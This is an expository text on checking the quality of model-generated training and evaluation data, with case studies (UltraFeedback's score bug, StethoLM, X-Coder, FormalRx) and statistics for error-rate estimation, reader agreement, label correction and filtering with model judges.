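In *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* on GitHub, an Argilla developer reported that responses GPT-4 had scored at 1 or less appeared in the data with scores such as 10, 8.0 or 7.5 (dvsrepo, 2023). Multiplying the low scores by ten would produce this pattern, and the developer suggested dividing the inflated scores by ten to correct them.

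To find the affected items, a colleague used a small model to classify the critiques as positive or negative, then searched for items with top scores but negative critiques. This search returned about 1,800, and Argilla put the total at roughly 2,000, or 3% of the dataset. The classifier also made mistakes, such as giving a 99% positive rating to a critique that began with the statement that the model had not followed the instruction and had produced no output.

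The colleague's figures also show how a summary statistic could have hidden the bug. Among about 62,700 records with a score of at least 5, higher scores went with more positive critiques, as they should (a correlation of 0.35). But among the roughly 10,000 of those with a score of at least 9, higher scores went with harsher critiques (a correlation of −0.60).

Without waiting for a corrected version, Argilla averaged GPT-4's four separate ratings, used the average to choose the better responses, and trained a model called Notus using the same method as Zephyr. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, Notus won 91.4% of the time and Zephyr 90.6%, a difference of about seven questions out of 805. On MT-Bench, which GPT-4 also grades, Notus scored 7.30 and Zephyr 7.34.

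The small gain can't simply be credited to removing the bug, because most of the difference between the two training sets came from a new definition of "better". The bug affected about 3% of the prompts, while the switch to averaged ratings changed the preferred response in about half of them. Argilla called it an open question which kind of score would work best once the data was fixed. The near-tie also shows why relying on proxy scores is risky. If changing half the preferred responses barely moves a benchmark, nobody would have found the bug from its scores.

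Argilla's staff had also missed that UltraFeedback used prompts from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2023) reported the overlap and left out TruthfulQA results when comparing models trained on the dataset. Argilla learned of this after it had trained Notus, and added a warning to its own results. Its catalogue, *preference datasets for dpo*, now lists a later version of UltraFeedback without those prompts.

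*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that a dataset of 60,908 prompts included 811 from TruthfulQA, nearly the whole benchmark of 817 questions. A person could read all 811 and see nothing wrong, because each is a good question. The problem is that they came from a benchmark, and finding that out takes a record of sources or a comparison with the benchmark's text. The overlap may have done less harm than its size suggests, because training a model on those 811 items alone barely changed its truthfulness score (from 56.6 to 55.7), while training on the full dataset raised it to 69.3.

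Even after both faults are fixed, people can disagree about which response in a pair is better. In 2026, *Helpful or Safe?* re-scored 500 random UltraFeedback pairs using reward models, which are trained to rate responses. Two general-purpose models agreed with the dataset's choice in 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs. A third model, trained to rate safety, agreed in only 45.2%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

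Some of the disagreement is probably error. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that its own reward model agreed with the labels on about 75% of pairs, and that student models did better on almost all benchmarks after the researchers removed the pairs where the reward model disagreed. The safety result is harder to explain as error. If one response is more helpful and the other is safer, the "better" label depends on which quality the builder wanted, and a reader can't judge the label until someone has written down which one that was.

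### Exploratory and structured reading in StethoLM

Some projects read samples twice, first to find the types of error and then to count them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *StethoLM* for 77,027 questions and answers about heart and lung recordings. The models that generated them, which included GPT-4o, worked without the audio, from brief annotations such as the diagnosis and the place on the chest. They had to write up to six different questions and answers from each.

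One of the researchers, who had clinical training, first read samples from all seven types of task to find recurring errors. The same researcher then took ten random pairs from each task and checked whether the answer matched the annotation, was medically reasonable, and did what the instruction asked, giving each pair one verdict.

| Verdict | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 56 | – |
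| Over-elaboration | 11 | For pneumonia with crackles, the answer adds fluid and collapsed air sacs |
| Invented sound | 2 | For wheezing, the answer adds rhonchi (low, snoring sounds) |
| Contradiction | 1 | The annotation rules out a murmur, but the answer suggests valve disease |

Nine of the ten detection pairs were accurate, compared with six of the ten pairs for differential diagnosis, the task of listing conditions that might explain a finding. Ten pairs are far too few to estimate a reliable rate, but they suggest that the generator made up details because the prompt asked for an explanation and supplied only a few words to base it on.

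The examples also show how easily an item can fit two types. In the pneumonia case, the annotation is "crackles", but the answer contains "coarse crackles". Coarse is an extra sound feature, so by the researchers' definition the answer also contains an invented sound. This matters because doctors distinguish coarse crackles from fine ones. A reader who can record several faults per item does not have to choose between the two types.

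Wang and colleagues regard over-elaboration as the less serious problem because the additions are medically sound. That is fair if the data is for teaching medicine, but their student model is supposed to report what it hears, and these answers train it to add details that aren't in the recording.

### Viewing tools

Generated data is usually stored in files with one long line per item, where equations and line breaks appear as raw code. Viewing tools make these files readable. *NeMo-Inspector* (Gitman, Gitman and Bakhturina, 2025) describes a free viewing tool from NVIDIA that displays formulas and program code properly. Users can sort, filter, label and edit items, compare the outputs of two models side by side, and test a revised prompt within the tool.

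Researchers cleaned GSM-Plus, a set of school maths problems made by altering existing ones in eight ways, such as changing the numbers. They had a Llama model solve each problem 50 times, then sorted the problems to find those on which it kept giving the same wrong answer. When a model gives the same "wrong" answer nearly every time, it may be right and the answer key wrong, whereas many different wrong answers probably mean it is struggling with the problem. Among the first ten problems, the researchers noticed some with two question marks, which left it unclear which question to answer. They could then search for every problem like that. They also found faulty answer keys by comparing altered problems with the originals.

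Gitman and colleagues report that the share of low-quality problems fell from 46.99% to 19.51%. They based this on ten random problems for each kind of alteration, drawn only from problems the model got wrong, so neither figure is an error rate for the whole dataset.

In a second project, the team compared solutions written in words with solutions written as code. The models often reasoned correctly in words but then made arithmetic mistakes. The team rewrote the training solutions so that each step contained one operation instead of several, and a student model's accuracy on a standard set of maths problems rose by 4.17%. The tool saved the team a lot of scrolling, but a person still had to notice details such as the second question mark.

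Other tools include Lilac, which is for exploring text datasets but does not display formulas, and LLM Comparator, which shows two models' answers side by side but does not let users edit them. *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* suggests a map that places similar texts close together and shows a text when the reader hovers over its point, which makes clumps of near-copies quick to spot. NeMo-Inspector accepts only one file format, and it runs whatever code its users write, so it is risky to open to outsiders. For a pilot of 100 short items, a spreadsheet is probably enough.

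### How reading fails

Readers get tired, and after eighty acceptable items they expect the next one to be acceptable too. Short sessions help, and so does rereading the first ten items at the end without looking at the earlier verdicts. If the verdicts have changed, the reader's standard has drifted and the items in between need rereading.

Errors in fluent text are harder to notice, because the text sounds right whether or not it is. Wang and colleagues tested their trained model on recordings that belonged to other questions. The similarity of its answers to the reference answers fell only from 71.8% to 63.6%, while the share that another model judged clinically correct fell from 47.8% to 31.9%. The wording stayed close to that of a good answer even when the content was wrong. A reader who goes by general impression can be misled in the same way. A more reliable method is to pick out a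 claim and check it by redoing the sum, opening the source or running the code.

A judge's written reasons can be persuasive in the same way. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, the person rereading the passages could see the model's explanation for each label. The researchers' rule was to base the verdict on the passage alone and use the explanation only to locate the relevant words and classify the mistake. They accepted that the model's framing might still influence the reader. This risk is an argument against the advice to show every field, but Argilla found its bug by putting critiques next to scores. A sensible compromise is to hide the judge's score and reasons until the reader has recorded a verdict, then reveal them and look for conflicts.

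Readers need the right training to spot some errors. Rhonchi often accompany wheezing, which is probably why the generator added them, and a reader with no medical knowledge would have no reason to object. Husain and Shankar warn that generated examples can miss details that matter in specialized domains. A non-expert can still check the format, the arithmetic and whether the fields are consistent, and leave the rest to someone qualified. Allowing "unsure" as a verdict, as the RVL-CDIP audit did, also helps, because a reader who must choose between right and wrong will tend to mark as right whatever they can't fault.

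## Estimating the error rate from a sample

Reading a few dozen items shows what the common errors look like. Estimating how often they occur requires checking a random sample against a fixed criterion, then calculating how far the sample's error rate could differ from the full dataset's by chance.

In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) checked a dataset of about 200,000 generated competitive programming problems. Each problem comes with a reference solution and tests, none of them written by a person. Language models wrote several candidate programs per problem, and a script ran them all on each test input. The most common output for each input became the expected answer, and the candidate that best matched the expected answers became the reference solution.

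The researchers drew 150 problems at random and checked them by hand. The problem was badly defined in 15 cases (10%), the reference solution was wrong in 19 (12.7%), and the tests had wrong expected answers in 19, though not necessarily the same 19.

### What 19 errors in 150 items prove

A different sample of 150 problems would probably have given a slightly different count. If 10% of all the solutions were wrong, a sample of 150 would contain 15 wrong ones on average, and any count from 8 to 22 would be unsurprising. A count of 19 is therefore compatible with a true rate of 10%, but not with 25%, because samples would then average 37 or 38 wrong solutions and almost never contain as few as 19.

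A 95% confidence interval is the range of true rates that are compatible with the count in this sense. The Wilson interval, a good default for error rates, includes a true rate r if the observed rate p is within 1.96 standard errors of it. For a sample of n items, the standard error is √(r(1 − r)/n). At r = 8.3% the standard error is 2.25 points, and 8.3 + 1.96 × 2.25 is 12.7, so 8.3% only just qualifies. At the other end, 18.9% only just qualifies. Solving for r gives both ends directly, with z = 1.96:

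(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The audit therefore puts the share of wrong solutions between about 8% and 19%, or roughly 17,000 to 38,000 wrong solutions in a dataset of 200,000 problems. The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives a similar interval (7.3% to 18.0%) but is unreliable when errors are rare. For a sample with no errors, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%.

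The precision of an estimated error rate depends heavily on the size of the sample and barely on the size of the dataset. A random sample of 150 problems gives about as precise an estimate for a dataset of 20 million as for one of 20,000. Halving the width of the confidence interval takes roughly four times as many sampled problems.

| Items checked | 95% interval if 10% are wrong | 95% upper bound if none are wrong |
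|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.3% to 21.4% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 5.5% to 17.4% | 3.0% |
| 200 | 6.6% to 14.9% | 1.5% |
| 400 | 7.4% to 13.3% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 8.3% to 12.0% | 0.3% |

The last column uses the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the error rate at about 3/n when n items contain no errors. If the true rate is r, the chance of finding no errors in n items is (1 − r)^n, which is close to e^(−nr) when r is small. That chance falls to 5% when nr is about 3. A reader who finds no errors in 30 items has therefore shown only that the error rate is probably below 10%.

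The number of items to check depends on the decision. Someone willing to train on this data if fewer than 20% of the solutions are wrong can stop at 150, because the whole interval lies below 20%. Someone building a test who can tolerate at most 1% wrong answers needs to check 300 items and find no errors. One error among the 300 would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%, and they would then need to check about 475 items in total, with no further errors, to bring it back to 1%.

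### Measuring again after a repair

Wu and colleagues traced 94% of the wrong expected outputs to one pattern. Some problems asked for a function without specifying how a program should read its input and print its result, and the tests for these problems had empty expected outputs. Presumably every candidate program defined the function but printed nothing, so the vote produced an empty output. Empty outputs are easy to detect automatically, and the researchers added a rule to reject this pattern before they built the final training set.

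By subtraction, the share of problems with wrong expected answers should have dropped from 12.7% to about 1%. But the 150 audited problems can't confirm this, because the researchers wrote the rule after seeing the errors in them. A builder who wrote a rule for every error in the sample would reduce the filtered sample's error rate to zero, but the dataset would still contain every kind of error that didn't appear in the sample.

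Suppose a dataset has ten kinds of error, each affecting a different 0.5% of the items. A sample of 150 items has a 47% chance of missing any given kind, so it misses four or five of them on average. After the builder writes a perfect rule for each kind found in the sample, about 2.4% of the items in the dataset are still wrong, and none of those items are in the original sample.

A fresh random sample from the filtered data avoids this problem. It also shows whether the rule catches variants of the fault, such as tests that expect the word "None" instead of an empty output. Wu and colleagues do not report a second audit, so the error rate of the expected answers in their final data is unknown. The rule also does not catch a wrong reference solution unless the same problem has an empty expected output.

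### Sampling by group

The X-Coder problems are written in the styles of three competition websites, with 70% following Codeforces, 15% AtCoder and 15% LeetCode. Only the LeetCode-style problems include starter code with a function to fill in. If the empty outputs occurred only in those problems, about four in five of them were affected. A simple random sample of 150 problems would include only about 22 in the LeetCode style.

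A stratified sample draws a chosen number of items from each group. Suppose an auditor reads 50 problems in each style and finds wrong expected answers in 1 Codeforces problem, no AtCoder problems and 40 LeetCode problems. The plain average is 41 out of 150, or 27%, which is far too high because LeetCode problems make up a third of the sample but only 15% of the data. Weighting each group by its share of the data gives 0.70 × 2% + 0.15 × 0% + 0.15 × 80%, or 13.4%. The margin of error is about 3 points either way, compared with more than 5 for a simple random sample of the same size. The auditor also learns that most of the errors are in the LeetCode problems.

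Drawing from each group in proportion to its size makes the weighting unnecessary, but it leaves small groups almost unchecked. In *FormalRx*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this with 52,521 deliberately faulty translations of mathematical statements into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A language model introduced each fault, and a label assigns it to one of 28 categories. The researchers checked 200 items drawn in proportion to category size and found 196 correct labels, an error rate of 2% with an interval from 0.8% to 5.0%.

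The smallest category contains 58 items, so a proportional sample of 200 would include any of them only about a fifth of the time. Its labels could all be wrong without noticeably affecting the estimated error rate. Anyone who needs reliable labels in every category has to sample a minimum number of items from each, then weight the results by category size.

### Samples that come in clumps

All these intervals assume that errors in different items are independent. That assumption fails when the sample contains groups of near-duplicates. One experimental version of the X-Coder data had 8,000 problems with eight solutions each. An auditor who read every solution to 19 of those problems would read 152 solutions, but these would not be 152 independent checks, because a badly defined problem is likely to make all eight of its solutions wrong.

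By a standard formula, n items sampled in groups of m carry as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent items, where ρ is the correlation between errors within a group. With eight solutions per problem and a correlation of 0.5, the 152 solutions are equivalent to about 34 independent ones. The interval for an observed error rate of 12.7% would then be roughly 5% to 28%, instead of 8% to 19%.

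Picking lines at random from the whole file gives a sound estimate of the error rate, even if the file is full of duplicates. If copies of one bad item make up a tenth of the file, they will make up about a tenth of the sample. The estimate can be wrong if the sample is chosen for convenience, such as the first 150 lines of the file or all the questions generated from a few documents.

Duplicates make a file's error rate a less reliable estimate of the generator's error rate. If a file contains 1,000 copies each of ten items and one item is wrong, its error rate is exactly 10%. But the file contains only ten independent attempts, so another such file from the same generator could easily have 0% or 30% errors.

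### What the percentage refers to

An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as an error. In *Agent-R²*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated about 4,000 office tasks for training agents. Each task has real files from the web and a rubric for grading the result. The researchers audited 100 tasks on five criteria.

| Criterion | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| The rubric item is valid | 99.8% of items |
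| The visual presentation is good | 97% of tasks |
| The attached files are consistent with each other | 95% of tasks |
| The question fully matches the intended workflow | 86% of tasks |
| The instruction and files are enough to complete the task | 85% of tasks |

The top figure is accurate, but quoting it alone would leave out that roughly one task in seven can't be completed. In one task with inconsistent files, the attachments mixed specifications for graphics processors with data on Bitcoin-mining machines. In the 14 tasks that failed on workflow, the questions were on the right topic, but some asked for a simple calculation where the workflow called for a causal analysis, and others left out a cross-check or a requested document.

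The error rate also depends on the unit being counted. Two of roughly a thousand rubric items were wrong, or about 0.2%. But a single wrong item can spoil the grading of a whole task, so the failure rate by task could be as high as 2%. X-Coder reports a similar gap from a test of its method on 500 real competition problems with known answers. The chosen solutions failed about 8% of the individual tests, but 15% of the solutions failed at least one.

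Separate pass rates also don't show how many items are free of faults. In the Agent-R² audit, the share of tasks that passed every check could be anywhere from 61%, if no task failed more than one check, to 85%, if the failures overlapped as much as possible. The auditors would have to count the tasks with no failures to find the actual share.

Two audits of the same pipeline can produce very different error rates. In a separate study for *FormalRx*, Lean experts judged the model that checks and corrects the fault labels, and found its output correct in 86.2% of 240 judgements. The error rate was therefore about 14%, with an interval from 10% to 19%, compared with 2% in the audit of 200 labels. Chance doesn't explain the gap, but a difference in criteria may. The experts assessed the model's account of where the fault was and how to fix it, as well as the label. Their items were also chosen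 to cover different levels of difficulty, which could have raised the error rate.

### Agreement between readers

A criterion is useful only to the extent that readers can apply it consistently. The usual check is to have two people judge some of the same items independently. Their agreement rate can mislead, because two readers who accept most items will often agree by chance. If each reader accepted 87.3% of the X-Coder solutions, chosen at random without looking at them, they would both accept about 76.2% and both reject about 1.6%, so they would agree on about 78%.

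Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. If the readers agree on a share A of the items, and chance alone would give agreement on a share C, kappa is (A − C)/(1 − C). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two readers of the X-Coder solutions who agreed on 90% of them would have a kappa of about 0.55, because chance alone would produce most of that agreement.

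Kappa depends heavily on C, the chance agreement. Wang and colleagues report that the experts judging fault labels agreed on 36 of 38 shared items, with a kappa of 0.895. The formula gives that value if chance agreement is 50%, as it would be if each expert accepted half the items. But the experts accepted about 86% of the labels overall. If they accepted the shared items at the same rate, chance agreement was 76% and kappa was about 0.78. For another step in the pipeline, the same correction lowers kappa from 0.84 to about 0.58. The experts still agreed well on the fault labels, but not as well as the published kappa suggests.

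Kappa can also be misleadingly low. When only 2% of items are wrong, two readers who each reject 2% at random agree on 96% of items. If the readers actually agree on 97%, their kappa is only 0.23. It is best to report the raw agreement, kappa, and the number of items each reader rejected.

Readers' mistakes distort the estimate most when real errors are rare. Suppose a reader catches 80% of bad items but wrongly rejects 2% of good ones. If 10% of the items are bad, the reader reports 9.8%, because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. If only 1% are bad, the same reader reports 2.8%, and most of the rejected items are fine. A second reader should therefore recheck every rejected item and some of the accepted ones before anyone publishes a low error rate.

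Two readers who agree can still both be wrong, so some projects build a small, carefully checked reference set. Wu, Peek and colleagues (2025), in *amc*, used a language model to sort astronomy papers by how they used a telescope, and found probable errors in the official labels. They checked only papers where the model disagreed with the label, which misses any wrong label the model agreed with. They concluded that they couldn't measure the labels' error rate without a "golden sample", in which several reviewers classify each paper independently and then discuss their disagreements to reach a consensus.

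### Correcting a figure that comes from model labels

A small sample of human labels can show how bad a model's labels are and also correct a figure calculated from them. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this correction technique, called prediction-powered inference, in 2023, according to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026). In its simplest form, the corrected figure is the average of the model's labels over all items, plus the average difference (human label minus model label) over a random sample that humans also labeled.

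Suppose a model labels 10,000 customer messages and marks 30% of them as complaints. People then label a random sample of 500 messages. They find 35 complaints that the model missed, which count as +1 each, and reject 15 that it marked, which count as −1 each. The other 450 messages count as 0. The average difference is (35 − 15)/500, or +4 percentage points, so the corrected share of complaints is 34%.

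Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 500 differences, and the resulting interval is about 31% to 37%. The human labels alone would give a wider interval, about 30% to 38%. To match the corrected figure's precision without the model, people would have to label more than 1,100 messages.

The gain depends on how often the model and the people agree. If they disagreed on 30% of the messages instead of 10%, the simple correction would be less precise than the 500 human labels alone. Later versions of the method give the model's labels less weight when they are unreliable. *Beyond Hard Labels* adds that keeping the model's probability for each label, instead of only its top choice, can also help.

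Auditors must choose messages at random, with a known chance of selection for each. If they check only the messages the model was unsure about, they will find more mistakes than usual, and the correction will be too large. They can oversample uncertain messages as long as every message has some chance of selection and the calculation weights each one to account for that chance. Design-based supervised learning, a related method from Egami and colleagues, extends the correction to regressions, which estimate how a label varies with something else, such as the customer's age. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) demonstrates ppi_py and dsl, the software for the two methods.

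The precision of the correction depends more on the number of messages humans label than on the share of the collection they label. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends that experts label 5–10% of the collection. For 10,000 messages, 5% is the 500 in the example. For 1,000 messages, it is only 50, and the correction would be uncertain by almost 9 percentage points either way. For 10 million, it is 500,000, far more than needed to estimate a single percentage.

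*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes a method that needs no human labels and instead compares three or more imperfect labellers. Any such method has to assume something about how the labellers' errors are related, and models tend to make the same mistakes. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, had several chat-style models judge whether tweets by members of the US Congress were uncivil. On average across pairs of models, both models were wrong on 52% of the tweets that at least one of them got wrong. If their errors had been independent, the overlap would have been about 13%.

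### How often uncorrected labels change a study's conclusion

A model can label almost every item correctly and still produce a false finding. Suppose 30% of messages from each of two groups of customers are complaints. A model misses 10% of the complaints from the first group and 30% from the second, perhaps because the second group writes more politely, and makes no other errors. It labels 94% of messages correctly, but it reports complaint rates of 27% and 21%. With 5,000 messages per group, the difference is about seven standard errors, and labelling more messages would only make the false finding look more certain. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) argues that choosing a labelling model means choosing a pattern of errors, and that different models can lead the same study to different results.

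The largest test so far is by Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science datasets and had 18 models label the texts with several prompts each, producing 13 million labels. They then used the human labels, and separately each set of model labels, to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion from the model labels as wrong when it differed from the one based on the human labels.

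The main result is a risk of about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest, compared with 53% for labels assigned at random. This risk is the average of the false-positive rate and the combined rate of missed and reversed effects. For GPT-4o, the model labels showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show one, the model labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed its direction in another 4%. The average of 26% and 36% is 31%.

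Accuracy gave only limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, a set of labels that scored 96% on a standard measure of accuracy still had a 16% risk. The choice between short and detailed prompts explained almost none of the variation in risk. Wrong conclusions were most common when a result was close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of those are less alarming than they sound, because a tiny change in the labels can push a borderline result across it. But errors were also common far from the threshold.

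Baumann and colleagues also showed how easily a researcher could cheat. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one. For 68% of those with a real difference, at least one combination reversed it. A reader of the study would see only the combination the researcher chose to report, which is a good reason to choose the model and prompt in advance.

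The best models in that test were of GPT-4o's generation. Newer ones make fewer mistakes, but the problem remains. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera tested models including GPT-5.5 on three political science datasets and found that the direction of an estimated relationship could depend on which set of labels they used. Correcting the estimates with a hand-labelled sample made them consistent with the result from human labels, but widened the confidence intervals.

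That loss of precision can be serious. In tests by Baumann and colleagues, corrections brought false positives down to the intended level but raised the share of real effects missed by as much as 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels alone gave a false-positive rate of about 10%, compared with 30–40% when the researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recovered much of the lost precision by combining labels from several models before applying the correction. With a very small human sample, however, a researcher may still have to choose between a precise estimate that could have the wrong sign and a valid one too imprecise to answer the question.

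## Filtering with automatic checks and model judges

When an audit finds too many wrong items, the builder can fix the generator, remove the bad items, or both. Removing them requires checking every item, which only a program can do in a large dataset. The most reliable filters check the narrowest properties, such as whether an answer is empty. A model judge can assess whether an answer is helpful, but its rating is less reliable.

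### Format rules and duplicate removal

A format rule can check that every field is present or that a label is one of the permitted options, but not whether the answer is correct.

The code that reads a judge's verdicts also needs checking. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a judge graded a small model's answers to trivia questions. The first run recorded 190 verdicts as "correct", 10 as "retracted" and none as "incorrect". The researchers had already read some wrong answers, so they knew the zero could not be right. Their program searched each verdict for the word "correct" first, so it counted "incorrect" verdicts as "correct".

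Duplicate filters compare the wording of items. Zhang and colleagues describe two common methods, Jaccard similarity and MinHash. Jaccard similarity is the number of words or phrases that two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either. MinHash estimates the same figure from short fingerprints, which is much faster. If two maths problems each have 20 different words and differ only in one number, they share 19 of 21 words, a similarity of 0.90. A filter with a cut-off of 0.8 would delete one of them, even though they have different answers. The same filter would keep both versions of a problem that the generator had thoroughly reworded.

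Removing duplicates can raise the error rate. If 150 of 1,000 items are wrong and 200 of the correct ones are duplicates, removing the duplicates raises the share of wrong items from 15% to 19%.

### Running code and checking proofs

Running a program shows what it does on the inputs tested. A proof checker can establish that a proof of a formal statement is valid for every case, but that statement may not match the original problem.

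In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex translated programming problems into formal specifications, which state precisely what a correct program must do. Of the 527 specifications that compiled, 191 (36%) did not match the intended meaning on at least one test case. The model then judged its own specifications, accepting 310 of the 336 that had passed the tests and 49 of the 191 that had failed. Keeping only the specifications it accepted would have cut the share of wrong ones from 36% to 14%.

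A model may also write the tests. For *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote programs to check whether an agent had completed its task. Depending on the model, these programs rejected 79–96% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21–70% of the valid ones. On code tasks, they accepted 40% of valid solutions on average, so a builder who filtered with them would get fairly clean data but throw away most of the good items.

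### Agreement among several answers

When no program can check an answer, the builder can generate several answers to the same question and keep the item only if they agree. This catches random errors, because a model rarely makes the same one every time. In *NoisyCoconut* (2026), which tested five models, the error rate was typically 40–70% when few answers agreed and generally below 15% when all agreed.

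Agreement among a model's answers is much less useful when its most frequent answer is wrong. Suppose the model gives one wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 40%. The majority of 11 answers will be wrong about 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98% of the time.

In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), all eight generated answers agreed for 55–59% of the questions on three medical benchmarks, and 13–22% of those unanimous answers were wrong. Telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none of the 746 majority answers. Giving it documents with evidence against the answer helped somewhat, reversing 14–27% of the wrong answers and only 3–6% of the right ones.

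Agreement between different models can be stronger evidence. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 hard science questions and none of 530 maths problems. The researchers inspected all six cases and concluded that four were real shared errors, each caused by a convention or rule of thumb that all the models applied.

Majority voting did much worse in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On questions that models got wrong, an average of 87% of the failing models chose the same wrong option. Combining a vote with running code doesn't guarantee correct answers either. X-Coder's reference solutions were checked with both methods, and 12.7% of those audited were wrong.

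### What a judge leaves behind

A model judge can assess qualities that automatic checks can't, such as whether a request is realistic. How much it improves the data depends on the share of wrong items it catches and the share of correct items it rejects.

Suppose 150 of 1,000 items are wrong, and a judge rejects 10% of the right ones, leaving 765. If the judge catches 70% of the wrong ones, 45 remain, so 5.6% of the kept items are wrong. If it catches only 30%, 105 remain, and 12.1% of the kept items are wrong. In general, a judge that catches a share c of the wrong items and rejects a share f of the right ones multiplies the ratio of wrong to right items by (1 − c)/(1 − f). A judge that caught only 10% of the wrong items here would leave the share of wrong items at 15%, because it would reject right and wrong items equally often.

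A second judge with the same two rates can help a lot or do harm, depending on whether it makes the same mistakes.

| Filter | Right items kept | Wrong items kept | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 850 | 150 | 15.0% |
| One judge that catches 30% | 765 | 105 | 12.1% |
| One judge that catches 70% | 765 | 45 | 5.6% |
| Two judges that each catch 70%, with independent errors | 689 | 14 | 1.9% |
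| Two judges that each catch the same 70% | 689 | 45 | 6.1% |

In the last row, the second judge catches none of the remaining wrong items but still rejects a tenth of the right ones, so the error rate goes up.

Real judges often catch closer to 30% of errors than 70%. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models judged feedback that language models had written on high-school students' faulty Python programs. Human experts had found about 7.5% of the feedback invalid. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Filtering with a judge at exactly 96% and 25% would lower the error rate only from 7.5% to about 6%. The judge would be right about 91% of the time, compared with 92.5% for accepting everything.

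A majority vote of all 14 model judges caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting any item that at least four judges marked as invalid caught 30.9% and kept 95.5% of the valid feedback.

Other tests have found the same leniency. In *ChartJudgeBench* (2026), one judge accepted 98.1% of the good charts but caught only 9.4% of the bad ones. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that 60–65% of the errors made by the three best small judges were wrong answers accepted as correct. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a better judge of maths answers, which accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. Some judges are too strict, like the reviewer model in AgentDrift, which rejected nearly all the records in one class of good records.

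Asking the same judge again has limited value. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), a model checks its own solutions in three ways: whether the question can be inferred from the answer, whether the answer contains errors, and whether it is complete. The model can repeat each check several times, and a solution must pass every time. Repetition removes wrong solutions that the judge catches only sometimes, but not those it always misses. It also rejects more correct solutions. If nine independent checks each wrongly rejected 10% of correct solutions, only 39% of those solutions would pass all nine.

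### The Excel formula-repair dataset

Singha, Aboah Boateng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Dataset Generation and Evaluation for Excel Formula Repair with LLMs*, filtered generated data by running the formulas and then using a model judge. Each item contains a small table, a faulty formula, a corrected formula and a user's request. The researchers checked and corrected 59 examples from an Excel forum by hand, then asked GPT-4o for 25 new items based on each. A program ran the formulas and kept an item only if the faulty formula produced the intended error and the corrected one ran without error. This left 1,095 of up to 1,475 items, and the judge accepted 618 of those.

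To check the judge, two members of the team labelled 24 of the items that had run correctly. They agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.60, but each agreed with the judge at only 0.42. The paper's closing discussion lists the judge's kappa as 0.25, with no explanation for the difference. Because the sample is so small, each kappa is uncertain by roughly 0.3 or more either way, so the gap between 0.60 and 0.42 could be due to chance.

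The disagreements are more informative than the kappas. In most of them, the judge accepted items whose formulas worked but whose tables were unrealistic. One table had the word "Three" in a column of unit prices. Running the formulas can't catch this, because it doesn't check whether the table looks like a normal price list.

The judge also changed the mix of items. It accepted 85% of the items about division by zero but only 27% of those about #VALUE! errors, which Excel shows when a formula receives the wrong type of data. As a result, division by zero rose from 26% of the items to 39%, and #VALUE! errors fell from 22% to 10%. The final dataset was also easier than the forum examples. GPT-4.1 repaired 80% of its formulas, compared with 41% of those from the forum. The generator probably caused part of this difference, but Singha and colleagues suggest that the filters also rejected complicated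 items more often.

### How often models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard of four-option questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On another, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above chance is expected, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. It is more worrying that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. A judge from another company can therefore still miss the generator's mistakes.

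Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how well nine judges from seven model families could tell whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. Under a formula that discounts correlated samples, the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on one dataset and better on the other two.

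Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. Those people disagreed on many items, so some of the shared errors may have been reasonable readings. However, a separate test on pairs of better and worse responses gave a similar result, with nine votes worth about two.

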